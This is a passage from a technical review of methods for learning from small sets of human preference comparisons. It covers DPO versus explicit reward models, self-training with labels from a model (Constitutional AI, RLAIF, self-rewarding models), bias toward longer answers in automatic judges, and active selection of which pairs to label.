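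For a small preference set, sensitivity to wording is the greater concern. A few hundred chosen answers show only a few of the ways to word a good answer, so nearly everything the policy later writes will be worded differently from the training data.

### Is writing a good answer harder than recognising one?

Implicit rewards may also be weaker because DPO has to learn a harder task. People can often recognise a correct solution they could not have found themselves. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, but a DPO policy can also write them. If learning an implicit reward required learning to write good answers, the implicit reward should be less accurate wherever writing a good answer is harder than recognising one.

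Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even if the policy almost never writes a correct answer. The policy only has to change the answers' relative probabilities. The implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy might write one only once in 45 million.

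A test of the argument used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. A 1-billion-parameter model learned from pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the model wrote no valid routes when asked to, even for networks in its training data.

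This is strong evidence that recognising good answers does not depend on being able to write them. As Razin and colleagues say, DPO policies might still give worse answers than RLHF policies because writing good answers is harder than recognising them. For example, a policy that ranks routes perfectly could still be unable to give a route to someone who needs one.

The team tested two other explanations. Explicit models kept their advantage when they used the representations of every token in an answer instead of only the last. They also kept it when the team removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

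### When the reward model is the weaker one

DPO works better when the reward model is too simple to represent what people prefer. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, where the first two are equally good and the third is bad. Suppose the reward model must score the third answer halfway between the first two. The comparisons show that the first two are equal, so the model gives all three the same score, and reinforcement learning changes nothing. A flexible policy trained with DPO would learn to avoid the third answer.

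The outcome reverses if the policy has this restriction and the reward model does not. The policy then has a single weight to adjust, and moving it makes one good answer more likely and the other less likely. Comparisons that favour the first good answer over the bad one push the weight one way, and those that favour the second push it equally hard the other way, so DPO leaves all three answers equally likely, however bad the third is. With an accurate reward model and a weak enough KL penalty, reinforcement learning would move the weight far in one direction or the other, and the policy would almost never produce the bad answer.

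With such a restricted policy, DPO's result can also depend on how often each pair appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives three answers true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the average reward from 1 to 1.17. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and 5 of each other pair, the probability of the best answer fell from 33% to 21%, and the average reward fell to about 0.9. Small preference sets can easily be this uneven by accident. The paper's variant, AuxDPO, kept the answers in the right order.

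A reward model can be too weak because it is much smaller than the policy, or because the developer has frozen most of its layers. Shi and colleagues tested the second case with a reward model in which only the last block and the scoring head could learn. DPO produced better policies than RLHF, according to a gold reward model. When they instead gave RLHF the gold model and froze half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better. However, the first comparison gave DPO an advantage because it received the gold model's exact preference probabilities for newly written answers, which a developer with a small, fixed set of human labels would not have.

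Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, RLHF has a constant error that more data cannot remove. With DPO, lowering β as the data grow can make the corresponding error shrink. This advantage does not extend to cases where the reward model is inaccurate only because it was trained on few labels, since DPO would have to learn from the same labels.

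DPO is also much simpler to run, since it trains one model on a fixed list of pairs and generates no new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that it needed little tuning. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. Shi and colleagues suspect that a weak reward model, based on GPT-2 Large, explains some of that success.

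### Choosing a method for a small set

A reward model is usually the better choice when labels are scarce but prompts are plentiful, because it can label as many new answers as the budget allows. In Galatolo and Beloucif's experiment, training on these labels generally beat training directly on the human comparisons when there were up to 1,000 comparisons, but not when there were 5,000.

DPO makes more sense when the developer has several thousand comparisons, and the answers in them came from the model being trained and already include the kind the developer wants. It also suits developers who cannot afford reinforcement learning, or who can only afford a reward model far weaker than the policy. If the answers came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model to imitate the chosen answers, so that it resembles the model that produced the data.

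Developers can rarely tell which method is better by testing both on their own data. With 200 held-out comparisons, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a typical difference of 3 points would be hard to detect.

A reward model can also label new answers for DPO training. Lin and colleagues tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model and GPT-4's labels from UltraFeedback. One round of ordinary DPO raised the model's win rate against GPT-4, according to an automatic judge, from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the new pairs, but only to 11.1% when the DPO policy labelled them with its own implicit reward. A team at Google DeepMind likewise found that online training without a reward model was not competitive.

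## Self-training on comparisons labelled by a model

A judge model trained on a few thousand human comparisons can label new pairs of responses, and a policy can then train on those labels as if people had supplied them. Self-training repeats this process, so each round's model helps produce the data for the next. Several experiments have found large gains from small seed sets, but most measured these gains with automatic judges, which tend to favour longer answers.

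### The loop and its judge

Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Collect a seed set of comparisons and fit a judge to it.
2. Take a batch of new prompts, which need no labels.
3. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
4. Have the judge mark the better and the worse answer.
5. Discard or soften the labels that the judge is least sure of.
6. Train the policy, the judge or both on the remaining pairs.
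7. Return to step 2 with the updated models.

The judge can be a reward model fitted to the seed set, or a language model that picks the better of two answers based on a written principle. The policy can also judge its own answers, because after DPO training its implicit reward ranks any two answers to the same prompt.

A reward model or an implicit reward relies only on the seed comparisons and whatever the underlying language model already represents. A prompted judge also draws on its developer's training, which often used a far larger collection of human labels. A written principle can also state the reason for a choice, which a comparison leaves out. For the question about the South African president, the principle could be to prefer the factually correct answer.

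Researchers used this kind of self-training on simulated agents before they applied it to reward models for language models. *SURF* (2022) trained a reward model on its own predicted labels for unlabelled pairs of behaviour clips. It used only high-confidence labels, because inaccurate ones could make learning much worse.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human comparisons about harmlessness with a language model's. The model made 182,831 comparisons by following 16 short principles. They kept 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, more than 40% of the total.

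The method starts with supervised fine-tuning on a model's rewrites of its own replies. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers ask the same model to criticise and rewrite its reply, and the new version explains that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy.

Next, the fine-tuned model generates two replies to each harmful prompt. A feedback model is given both replies, as options "A" and "B", along with a randomly chosen principle, such as preferring the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. A reward model is trained on these labels together with human labels, and the remaining steps are the same as in ordinary RLHF.

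Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked much better than marking one reply as better. With a target probability of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the two rewards differ by 0.41, whereas a hard label keeps pushing them further apart. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually gave its choice a probability close to 1. Limiting its probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

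Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the older human labels had rewarded evasive replies, while the new evaluators had instructions to prefer replies in which the model explained its objections. The result is therefore better evidence that principles can be changed quickly than that a model judges harm better than people do.

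The models could also over-optimise. After too much training, some added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, whereas a team relying on human labels would have had to buy new ones.

Anthropic still uses written principles to train Claude. According to its earlier post, *Claude's Constitution*, contractors' comparisons previously set a model's values only implicitly. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of it, with contributions from several Claude models. According to the accompanying post, *Claude's New Constitution*, the document is even more central to training than the earlier principles were, and Claude uses it to produce many kinds of synthetic training data. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes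 New Claude AI Constitution* that the constitution's uses include ranking responses. Anthropic has not given the proportions of human and machine labels.

### Human and machine labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and model labels. They trained reward models on the same pairs of answers, labelled either by people or by PaLM 2 Large, a model much bigger than the policy. People then judged answers from the policies trained with these reward models.

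| Result, judged by people | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In head-to-head comparisons of summaries and helpful replies, people liked the two policies about equally. This evidence is stronger than that in most work on self-training, because people did the final judging.

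The team still used 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons per task to test how well different prompts made the AI labeller agree with people. Asking the labeller to explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding eight worked examples to detailed instructions lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. A small preference set may therefore be more useful for testing a prompted labeller than for providing examples for its prompt. The best agreement on summaries, 78%, somewhat overstates how well the labeller matches people, because the test included only pairs on which the human labellers were confident.

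Smaller labellers agreed with people less often and were more biased by which answer came first. Lee and colleagues reduced this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A labeller as small as the policy agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs. Even so, people preferred summaries from the policy trained on its labels to the starting model's 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the large labeller. In the dialogue task, the starting policy itself scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained policy's replies 66% of the time.

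### A model that scores its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained one model both to answer prompts and to judge answers. They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 3,200 human-written examples of good answers, and 1,630 examples of how to score answers out of five. A model wrote the scores and explanations in the scoring examples, and the team kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as humans had.

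In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. For each prompt, the team paired the answers that had the highest and lowest average scores, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second produced 6,942. The win rates against GPT-4 Turbo are based on GPT-4's judgments.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
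|---|---|---|---|
| After seed training | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The judge improved far more from the seed scoring examples than from training on its own labels. It agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs without the examples. Adding them raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-training raised it by another 3. Agreement also depended heavily on the scoring prompt. The model that scored 65.1% would have scored 26.6% with a different five-point prompt.

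Answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the higher win rate. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. Training still depended partly on an outside model, because the researchers used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop each round.

Mathematics and reasoning improved less than other subjects. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead. Yuan and colleagues ran only a few rounds and expect the gains to level off in practice.

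### Who labelled UltraFeedback

GPT-4 produced every label in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), but many researchers who experiment with small preference sets take their seed comparisons from it and call them human. Four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each of the dataset's 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored them from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Other researchers turn these scores into comparisons.

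The team checked GPT-4's labels by asking three students to compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time, while the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would score 33%. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the students on 68.6% of pairs.

By that measure, GPT-4 was about as representative as any one student. But an average can hide consistent differences. On one set of prompts, the students preferred the team's trained model to its competitor 68% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 57% of the time. On another set, the students preferred it 46% of the time and GPT-4 61%. These differences nearly cancelled out in the average over three sets, which was 64% for the students and 67% for GPT-4.

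### Spread Preference Annotation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Spread Preference Annotation*, 2024) tested the full loop with a seed set of 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, or 3.3% of the dataset. They describe these labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that could follow instructions but had no preference training.

The method first trains the language model on the seed set with DPO, then runs three rounds of self-training on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to every prompt and scores them with its own implicit reward. The reference model for this reward is always the model before any preference training. The method labels the answer with the higher implicit reward as better, without recording how much better, and trains on the pair with DPO.

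To limit the damage from wrong labels, Kim and colleagues softened the least confident 10%. For those pairs, the loss gives a weight of 0.9 to the recorded label and 0.1 to its opposite. They estimated confidence with an imaginary, more strongly trained policy, whose outputs before conversion to probabilities are

(1 + λ) × current policy's outputs − λ × reference model's outputs.

The reference model here is the policy from the previous round, and λ fell from 1/2 in the first round to 1/4 and then 1/8. This refinement adds little computation but contributed only a small part of the improvement.

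The next table shows win rates against GPT-4 on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. The length-controlled rate uses a statistical model to remove the effect of answer length.

| Training | GPT-4 labels used | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 7.6% | 4.7% | 901 |
| DPO on the seed set | 2,000 | 9.0% | 7.7% | 1,802 |
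| Self-training, round 1 | 2,000 | 11.9% | 13.0% | 2,150 |
| Self-training, round 2 | 2,000 | 16.2% | 19.9% | 2,749 |
| Self-training, round 3 | 2,000 | 15.4% | 21.1% | not given |
| Standard training on all labels | about 60,000 | 11.8% | 10.0% | 1,552 |

Self-training raised the raw win rate from 7.7% to 21.1%, but the length-controlled rate only from 9.0% to 15.4%. Longer answers therefore account for much of the raw gain. Answers grew longer even though the team capped those used in self-training at 300 tokens, or about 900 characters. Penalising length during labelling shortened the second-round answers to 2,448 characters, but also lowered the length-controlled rate to 14.5%.

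The final round added 30,000 machine labels, more than the first two rounds combined, but the length-controlled win rate fell slightly. Runs with different seed sets varied by more than this, scoring between 13.8% and 16.4% after two rounds, so the win rate had probably levelled off rather than begun to decline.

The self-trained policy also beat the one trained on all the labels, 15.4% to 11.8%. But the fully labelled dataset contains answers from other models, whereas self-training used new answers from the policy itself. A fairer test would also have GPT-4 label the policy's own new answers. Because GPT-4 both labelled the seed set and judged the results, the experiment measures how well a policy can extend GPT-4's preferences beyond the seed set, and those preferences may differ from people's.

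### How much the seed set matters

Kim and colleagues repeated two rounds of self-training with different seed sizes.

| Seed comparisons | DPO only, length-controlled | Self-training, length-controlled | DPO only, raw | Self-training, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 (0.8%) | 7.9% | 10.4% | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| About 1,000 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 12.4% | 5.5% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 (3.3%) | 9.0% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 19.9% |
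| About 6,000 (10%) | 11.4% | 18.5% | 9.3% | 23.8% |

Self-training raised the length-controlled win rate at every seed set size, but it did not make up for a small seed set. It added 2.5 points with 500 comparisons and about 7 with 2,000 or 6,000. Training on 6,000 comparisons without self-training reached 11.4%, compared with 10.4% for self-training from 500. However, self-training from 500 had the higher raw win rate of the two.

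The loop can also run without a seed set of preference comparisons. Kim and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned Mistral model, which had already learned from other training what a good answer looks like. They used the base model as the reference, so the implicit reward reflected what instruction tuning had changed. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%, and the raw win rate from 6.3% to 9.8%.

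The gains were smaller for other models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gained 9.5 points in raw win rate over DPO on the seed set, but only 0.9 after controlling for length. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, stopped improving after one round.

Kim and colleagues also compared their judge with PairRM, a small reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons. After one round of training from the same starting policy, the implicit reward gave a length-controlled win rate of 15.1%, compared with 13.6% for PairRM. The gap in raw win rate was much larger, at 19.6% to 13.7%. By contrast, Lin and colleagues got better policies when an explicit reward model relabelled the comparisons. Lin and colleagues' reward model was trained on the same labels as their policy, whereas PairRM was trained on a different mix of data, so we can't tell from these two results which kind of judge is better.

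### Random errors and systematic ones

Random labelling errors average out over many pairs, but systematic errors don't. Suppose people always prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, but the judge gets 30% of such pairs wrong at random. Suppose also that people don't care about length, but the longer answer happened to win 54% of 500 seed comparisons. A gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Since answers differ in dozens of ways, a seed set of this size will probably contain a few such accidents. If the judge learns this one and passes it on, its labels will look like this, with 95% margins of error:

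| New pairs labelled | Labels favouring the accurate answer | Labels favouring the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% ± 9 | 54% ± 10 |
| 2,000 | 70% ± 2 | 54% ± 2 |
| 50,000 | 70% ± 0.4 | 54% ± 0.4 |

More labels make the preference for accuracy clearer, but they also make the accidental preference for length look more certain. By 50,000 pairs, the labels give a new model strong evidence for both preferences.

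Hard labels can make this worse. If two answers differ only in length, a judge that gives the longer one a 54% chance of being better will mark it as better every time. Constitutional AI avoided this by using the feedback model's probabilities as labels.

The bias can then grow from round to round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the policy's reward for an answer is the log probability it already gives that answer. If training reaches its objective exactly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A policy that writes the longer of two equally good answers 54% of the time will do so 58% of the time after one round, 66% after two and 78% after three.

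The same process helps when the policy is usually right. A policy that gives the correct one of two answers 60% of the time improves to 69% after one round, but one that is right 40% of the time drops to 31%. The loop makes the policy more consistent but adds no information about which answer people prefer. Kim and colleagues tried a judge that used only the current policy's probabilities. One round raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.6% to 12.8%, less than the 15.1% achieved with the implicit reward.

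Machine labels depend only on the seed set, the models and the new prompts. Self-training on these labels can help a lot because it draws on knowledge the models already have, but it cannot teach them a human preference that is missing from both the seed set and their earlier training.

### Keeping only the confident labels

Self-training can also improve the reward model itself. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on part of a large collection of comparisons and used it to label the rest. They then trained it on the original labels and the new labels to which it had given a probability of at least 0.8. The collection mixed human labels, forum votes and labels from models.

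The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with one-sixteenth of the labels, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model started with a quarter.

| Training | Llama 3, 43,750 labels | Gemma, 175,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled part only | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| One round of self-training | 79.0% | 55.3% |
| Two rounds | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Three rounds | 84.2% | 62.5% |
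| All original labels | 86.2% | 65.8% |

Self-training closed 88% of the gap to full labelling for Llama and 76% for Gemma, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The self-trained Gemma reward model also produced a better policy, as judged by GPT-4. However, even the smaller of these labelled sets has far more than 2,000 comparisons. He et al. warn that a first model trained on very few labels may be too weak to label the rest well, and its mistakes may then spread.

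*West-of-N* (2024) chooses pairs that are easier to label correctly. It samples many answers to a prompt and pairs the ones that the current reward model ranks best and worst. It then keeps only the pairs that the model labels most confidently, because an imperfect model often mislabels pairs.

Confidence filtering mainly removes the judge's low-confidence mistakes. A judge that overrates length may be most confident about pairs that differ greatly in length, and the filter keeps those pairs. RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category gives some evidence of this, because its correct answers tend to be shorter than the incorrect ones, while in the ordinary chat category they tend to be longer. He and colleagues also applied their method to PairRM, without using any of their dataset's original labels. Over three rounds, PairRM's overall accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on Chat Hard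 fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Self-training does not always preserve such a bias. Llama 3 scored 40.8% on Chat Hard after training on the labelled part of the data, and 59.2% after three rounds of self-training. Gemma stayed at 36.0%, but even training on all the original labels raised its score only to 37.5%. He and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less capacity to learn both kinds of chat comparison. A stronger model may use what it has learned about good answers to overcome a bias in its first few labels.

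### Bringing in a judge from outside

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges also tend to favour models similar to themselves. A policy that judges its own answers is therefore likely to reward its own habits. A judge from another model family will have different habits, so it can correct some of the policy's errors.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, rewarded a policy for writing answers to which a scoring model assigned high probability. They used UltraFeedback's prompts without its labels. Two automatic judges compared a trained 500-million-parameter Qwen model with its untrained version. The trained version won 63% of the time when it had scored its own answers in training, and 70% when a larger Gemma model had scored them. But it also won 55.8% of the time with a randomly initialised scorer that knew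 nothing about language. Nearly half of the self-scored model's advantage over an even split might therefore have had nothing to do with the scorer's knowledge.

Using a larger Qwen judge did not help further, which suggests that the change of model family mattered as well as size. Another model in the study scored 44% against a version trained with DPO on labelled comparisons. On 805 prompts, this is a small but clear loss, though Gorbett and Shirazi call it a match. They also warn that a policy could drift towards the outside judge's style, which would replace one systematic error with another.

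### Using human labels to correct the judge

People can also label some of the same pairs as the judge to measure its bias and correct for it. Liu and colleagues describe recent theoretical work that gives conditions for recovering people's preferences from many biased machine labels and a few human ones.

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer the longer answer, and has 500 human labels and a practically unlimited number of machine labels. Using the machine labels to make the best linear correction to the human estimate multiplies its variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. If the humans and the model each choose the longer answer about half the time and agree on 70% of pairs, ρ is 0.4, and the 500 human labels give as precise an estimate as about 600 would without the machine labels. The equivalent number of human labels is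 about 730 with 78% agreement and about 1,390 with 90%.

This calculation covers only one average, and machine labels can be much more useful for training a policy on new prompts. But it shows why a judge that agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another can replace few human labels when the aim is to detect the judge's own bias. Lee and colleagues found that training with both human and AI feedback brought no improvement over human feedback alone, though they suspect other ways of combining the two might work better.

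## Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

Generating another pair of answers costs almost nothing compared with paying a person to judge it. A developer who can afford 1,000 human comparisons can therefore generate many thousands of pairs and ask people only about those likely to improve the reward model most. Researchers call this active preference learning. In some experiments it greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but in others random pairs worked just as well. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated labellers.

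### What makes a comparison informative

Comparing two random answers often reveals little about people's preferences because both answers mean the same thing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Two of the model's answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person's choice between them would reveal almost nothing, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would show how people think the comment should be read.

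A comparison can also teach little because the winner is obvious. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. They measure the value of a comparison by its Fisher information, which describes how precisely data determine a model's weights. For a reward model with a single feature, one comparison contributes

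(difference in the feature)² · p(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. With many features, the squared difference becomes a matrix. The first factor is close to zero when two answers say the same thing. The second is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

A comparison is more informative when the answers differ more and when the winner is harder to predict. With a single feature, these two factors conflict, because a bigger difference also makes the winner more predictable. Their product is largest at a reward gap of 2.4, where the better answer should win 92% of the time. With many features, two answers can differ greatly and still have almost equal rewards, perhaps because one is more accurate and the other is clearer. Those pairs are especially informative because both factors are large. *Towards Optimality in Active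 Preference Learning* (2026) also recommends asking about near-ties. But near-ties are useful only when the answers differ in content, unlike "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

Shen, Sun and Ton choose each batch so that its pairs together cover as many directions in the feature space as possible, which statisticians call D-optimality. They tested two versions of this rule against six other methods, using three language models and labels from gold reward models. Reward models trained on the D-optimal batches generally needed the fewest labels to learn to rank answers, and their results varied least between runs. The D-optimal rules also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining took only minutes, because the reward model was a small network on fixed embeddings.

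In most cases, all the methods learned faster when they could also compare answers to different prompts. This may not hold for people. A gold reward model can compare any two answers by their scores, but a person may have no sensible way to decide whether a summary about fleas is better than one about a wedding dress.

### Why answers from the current policy teach more

In offline collection, people make all their comparisons before training begins, using the starting model's answers. In online collection, they compare answers from the policy as it changes during training. Offline comparisons become less relevant as the policy improves, because the starting model rarely writes the kinds of answers the policy now writes.

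*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of forming pairs of answers, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and labels from a reward model. The first takes both answers from the current policy. The second takes one from the previous round's policy and the other from the starting model. After three rounds, the average reward had risen from the starting model's −7.92 to 0.21 with the first method and −2.63 with the second. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pairs including the starting model were often too easy for the policy to learn much from.

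### Collecting labels 64 at a time

Asghari and colleagues combine online collection with active selection. They start with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has learned from example answers but not from preferences. Each round has six steps:

1. Take 64 new prompts and sample 16 answers to each from the current policy.
2. Score the answers with 100 small reward heads that share one language model.
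3. For each prompt, find the pair, out of 120 possible ones, whose predicted preference varies most across the heads.
4. Collect one label for that pair.
5. Update the reward model with the 64 new labels.
6. Update the policy with the new reward model and return to step 1.

The 100 heads only measure uncertainty, and a separate main head supplies the rewards for training the language model. Each of the 100 heads sums the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The random weights make the heads' outputs differ at first. Learning from the labels should shrink these differences on the kinds of answers that the labels cover, but not on other kinds. The extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

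Suppose half the heads predict a 90% chance that people will prefer flea summary B to summary A, and the other half predict 10%. The variance of their predictions is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right. If every head instead predicts that people would be evenly split, the variance is zero and another label would change little. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so a rule that chose comparisons only by how close that average is to 50% could not distinguish them.

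The method can identify uninformative pairs before it has any labels, because two answers with nearly the same internal representation get nearly the same score from each head, whatever its weights. Asghari and colleagues took the "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." example from heads not yet trained on any comparisons.

In step 6, the update changes the probability of an answer Y, when paired with another answer Y′, in proportion to

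P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε.

Here ε is a small positive number that the team calls an "affirmative nudge". Without it, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, the two answers receive signals of +0.2 and −0.2. An ε of 0.05 would change these to +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge may help because lowering an answer's probability shifts probability to answers that nobody has compared, while the extra positive signal favours answers that the policy already writes. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate instead gave worse policies.

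The reward model also lets the policy learn from pairs that have no labels. In the online algorithm, each round trains the policy on 256 pairs, of which only 64 have labels. The other 192 match answers that the reward model scores high with ones it scores low, and 128 of them come from a second batch of prompts that needs no labels. This may explain why even the best version the team tried without a reward model fell well short of the online algorithm with one, though it improved somewhat on offline RLHF.

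### The measured gain and the projected one

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Only part of this tenfold reduction in labels comes from choosing pairs well. Online training with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, as did a version that retrained everything after each 25,600 labels. Choosing pairs by uncertainty then brought another large improvement.

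All the labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It calculated the probability of each choice and drew the label at random using those probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as human ones are. The same reward model also evaluated the final policies, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns one simulated labeller's preferences. Other researchers cannot easily check the result, because the prompts are internal and the paper deliberately omits details needed to reproduce it.

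The paper also mentions a thousandfold gain, but this is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then extended the curves until the new algorithm had one million labels and offline RLHF had one billion. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

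Small errors in the fit would change the projection greatly. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at one million labels would be about 230. The original two figures also imply that the curves cross at about 3,000 labels, below which the new algorithm would have no advantage. This calculation is rough because the numbers are rounded, but it is a reason not to expect a tenfold gain with only 1,000 comparisons. The earlier law that gains grow with √(log M) does not help here, because it does not cover adaptive collection, which was left to future work.

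According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier active methods reported savings of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. The selection method keeps the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, then chooses the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. In tests on policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with labels from several reward models and from GPT-5 models, selected pairs gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random ones. Selection also made each cycle take about 20 times as long, although this would matter less to a developer who was waiting for human labellers anyway.

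Selecting pairs did help in one unstable case. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned harmlessness from a safety reward model, using random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the score hardly changed.

These results do not directly contradict Google DeepMind's. Oh's rule tends to select pairs with predictable labels, because a large gap in implicit reward means the policy already strongly favours one answer. Asghari's rule instead selects pairs on which the heads disagree.

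The best rule also depends on what the labels are for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules on the UltraFeedback prompts, with answers from 30 models and labels from a language model. They used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows improvements over the base model in percentage points. The policy scores are averages over four benchmarks, and the reward model scores come from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

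| How the pairs were chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

For DPO, pairs with a large expected gap worked far better than uncertain ones, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them beat 60,000 random pairs. But the bottom row suggests that much of this gain has little to do with learning preferences. The method in that row always marks a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter one's, without asking a judge. A policy can improve by learning to write more like the larger model, even though the developer learns almost nothing new about people's preferences from such predictable labels.

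The reward model column is a better guide for a developer who wants to learn what people prefer. For reward models, uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones, and pairs with a large plausible gap did better than both. Active selection reduced the data needed by less than it did for DPO, and reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset.

The mix of answers may explain why choosing pairs with large gaps worked here but not for Oh and colleagues. A pool of 30 models contains both very good and very bad answers to most prompts, while answers from a single policy are usually closer in quality.

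### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, DEPO, tries to change which answers the policy writes. It adds a term to the DPO objective that favours answers unlike those in earlier comparisons. If the features of two answers differ by ψ, the bonus is

b = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where γ sets the size of the bonus and V is a matrix that records how thoroughly past comparisons have covered each direction in the feature space. The bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons in a given direction. It is therefore about five times as large after 4 comparisons as after 100.

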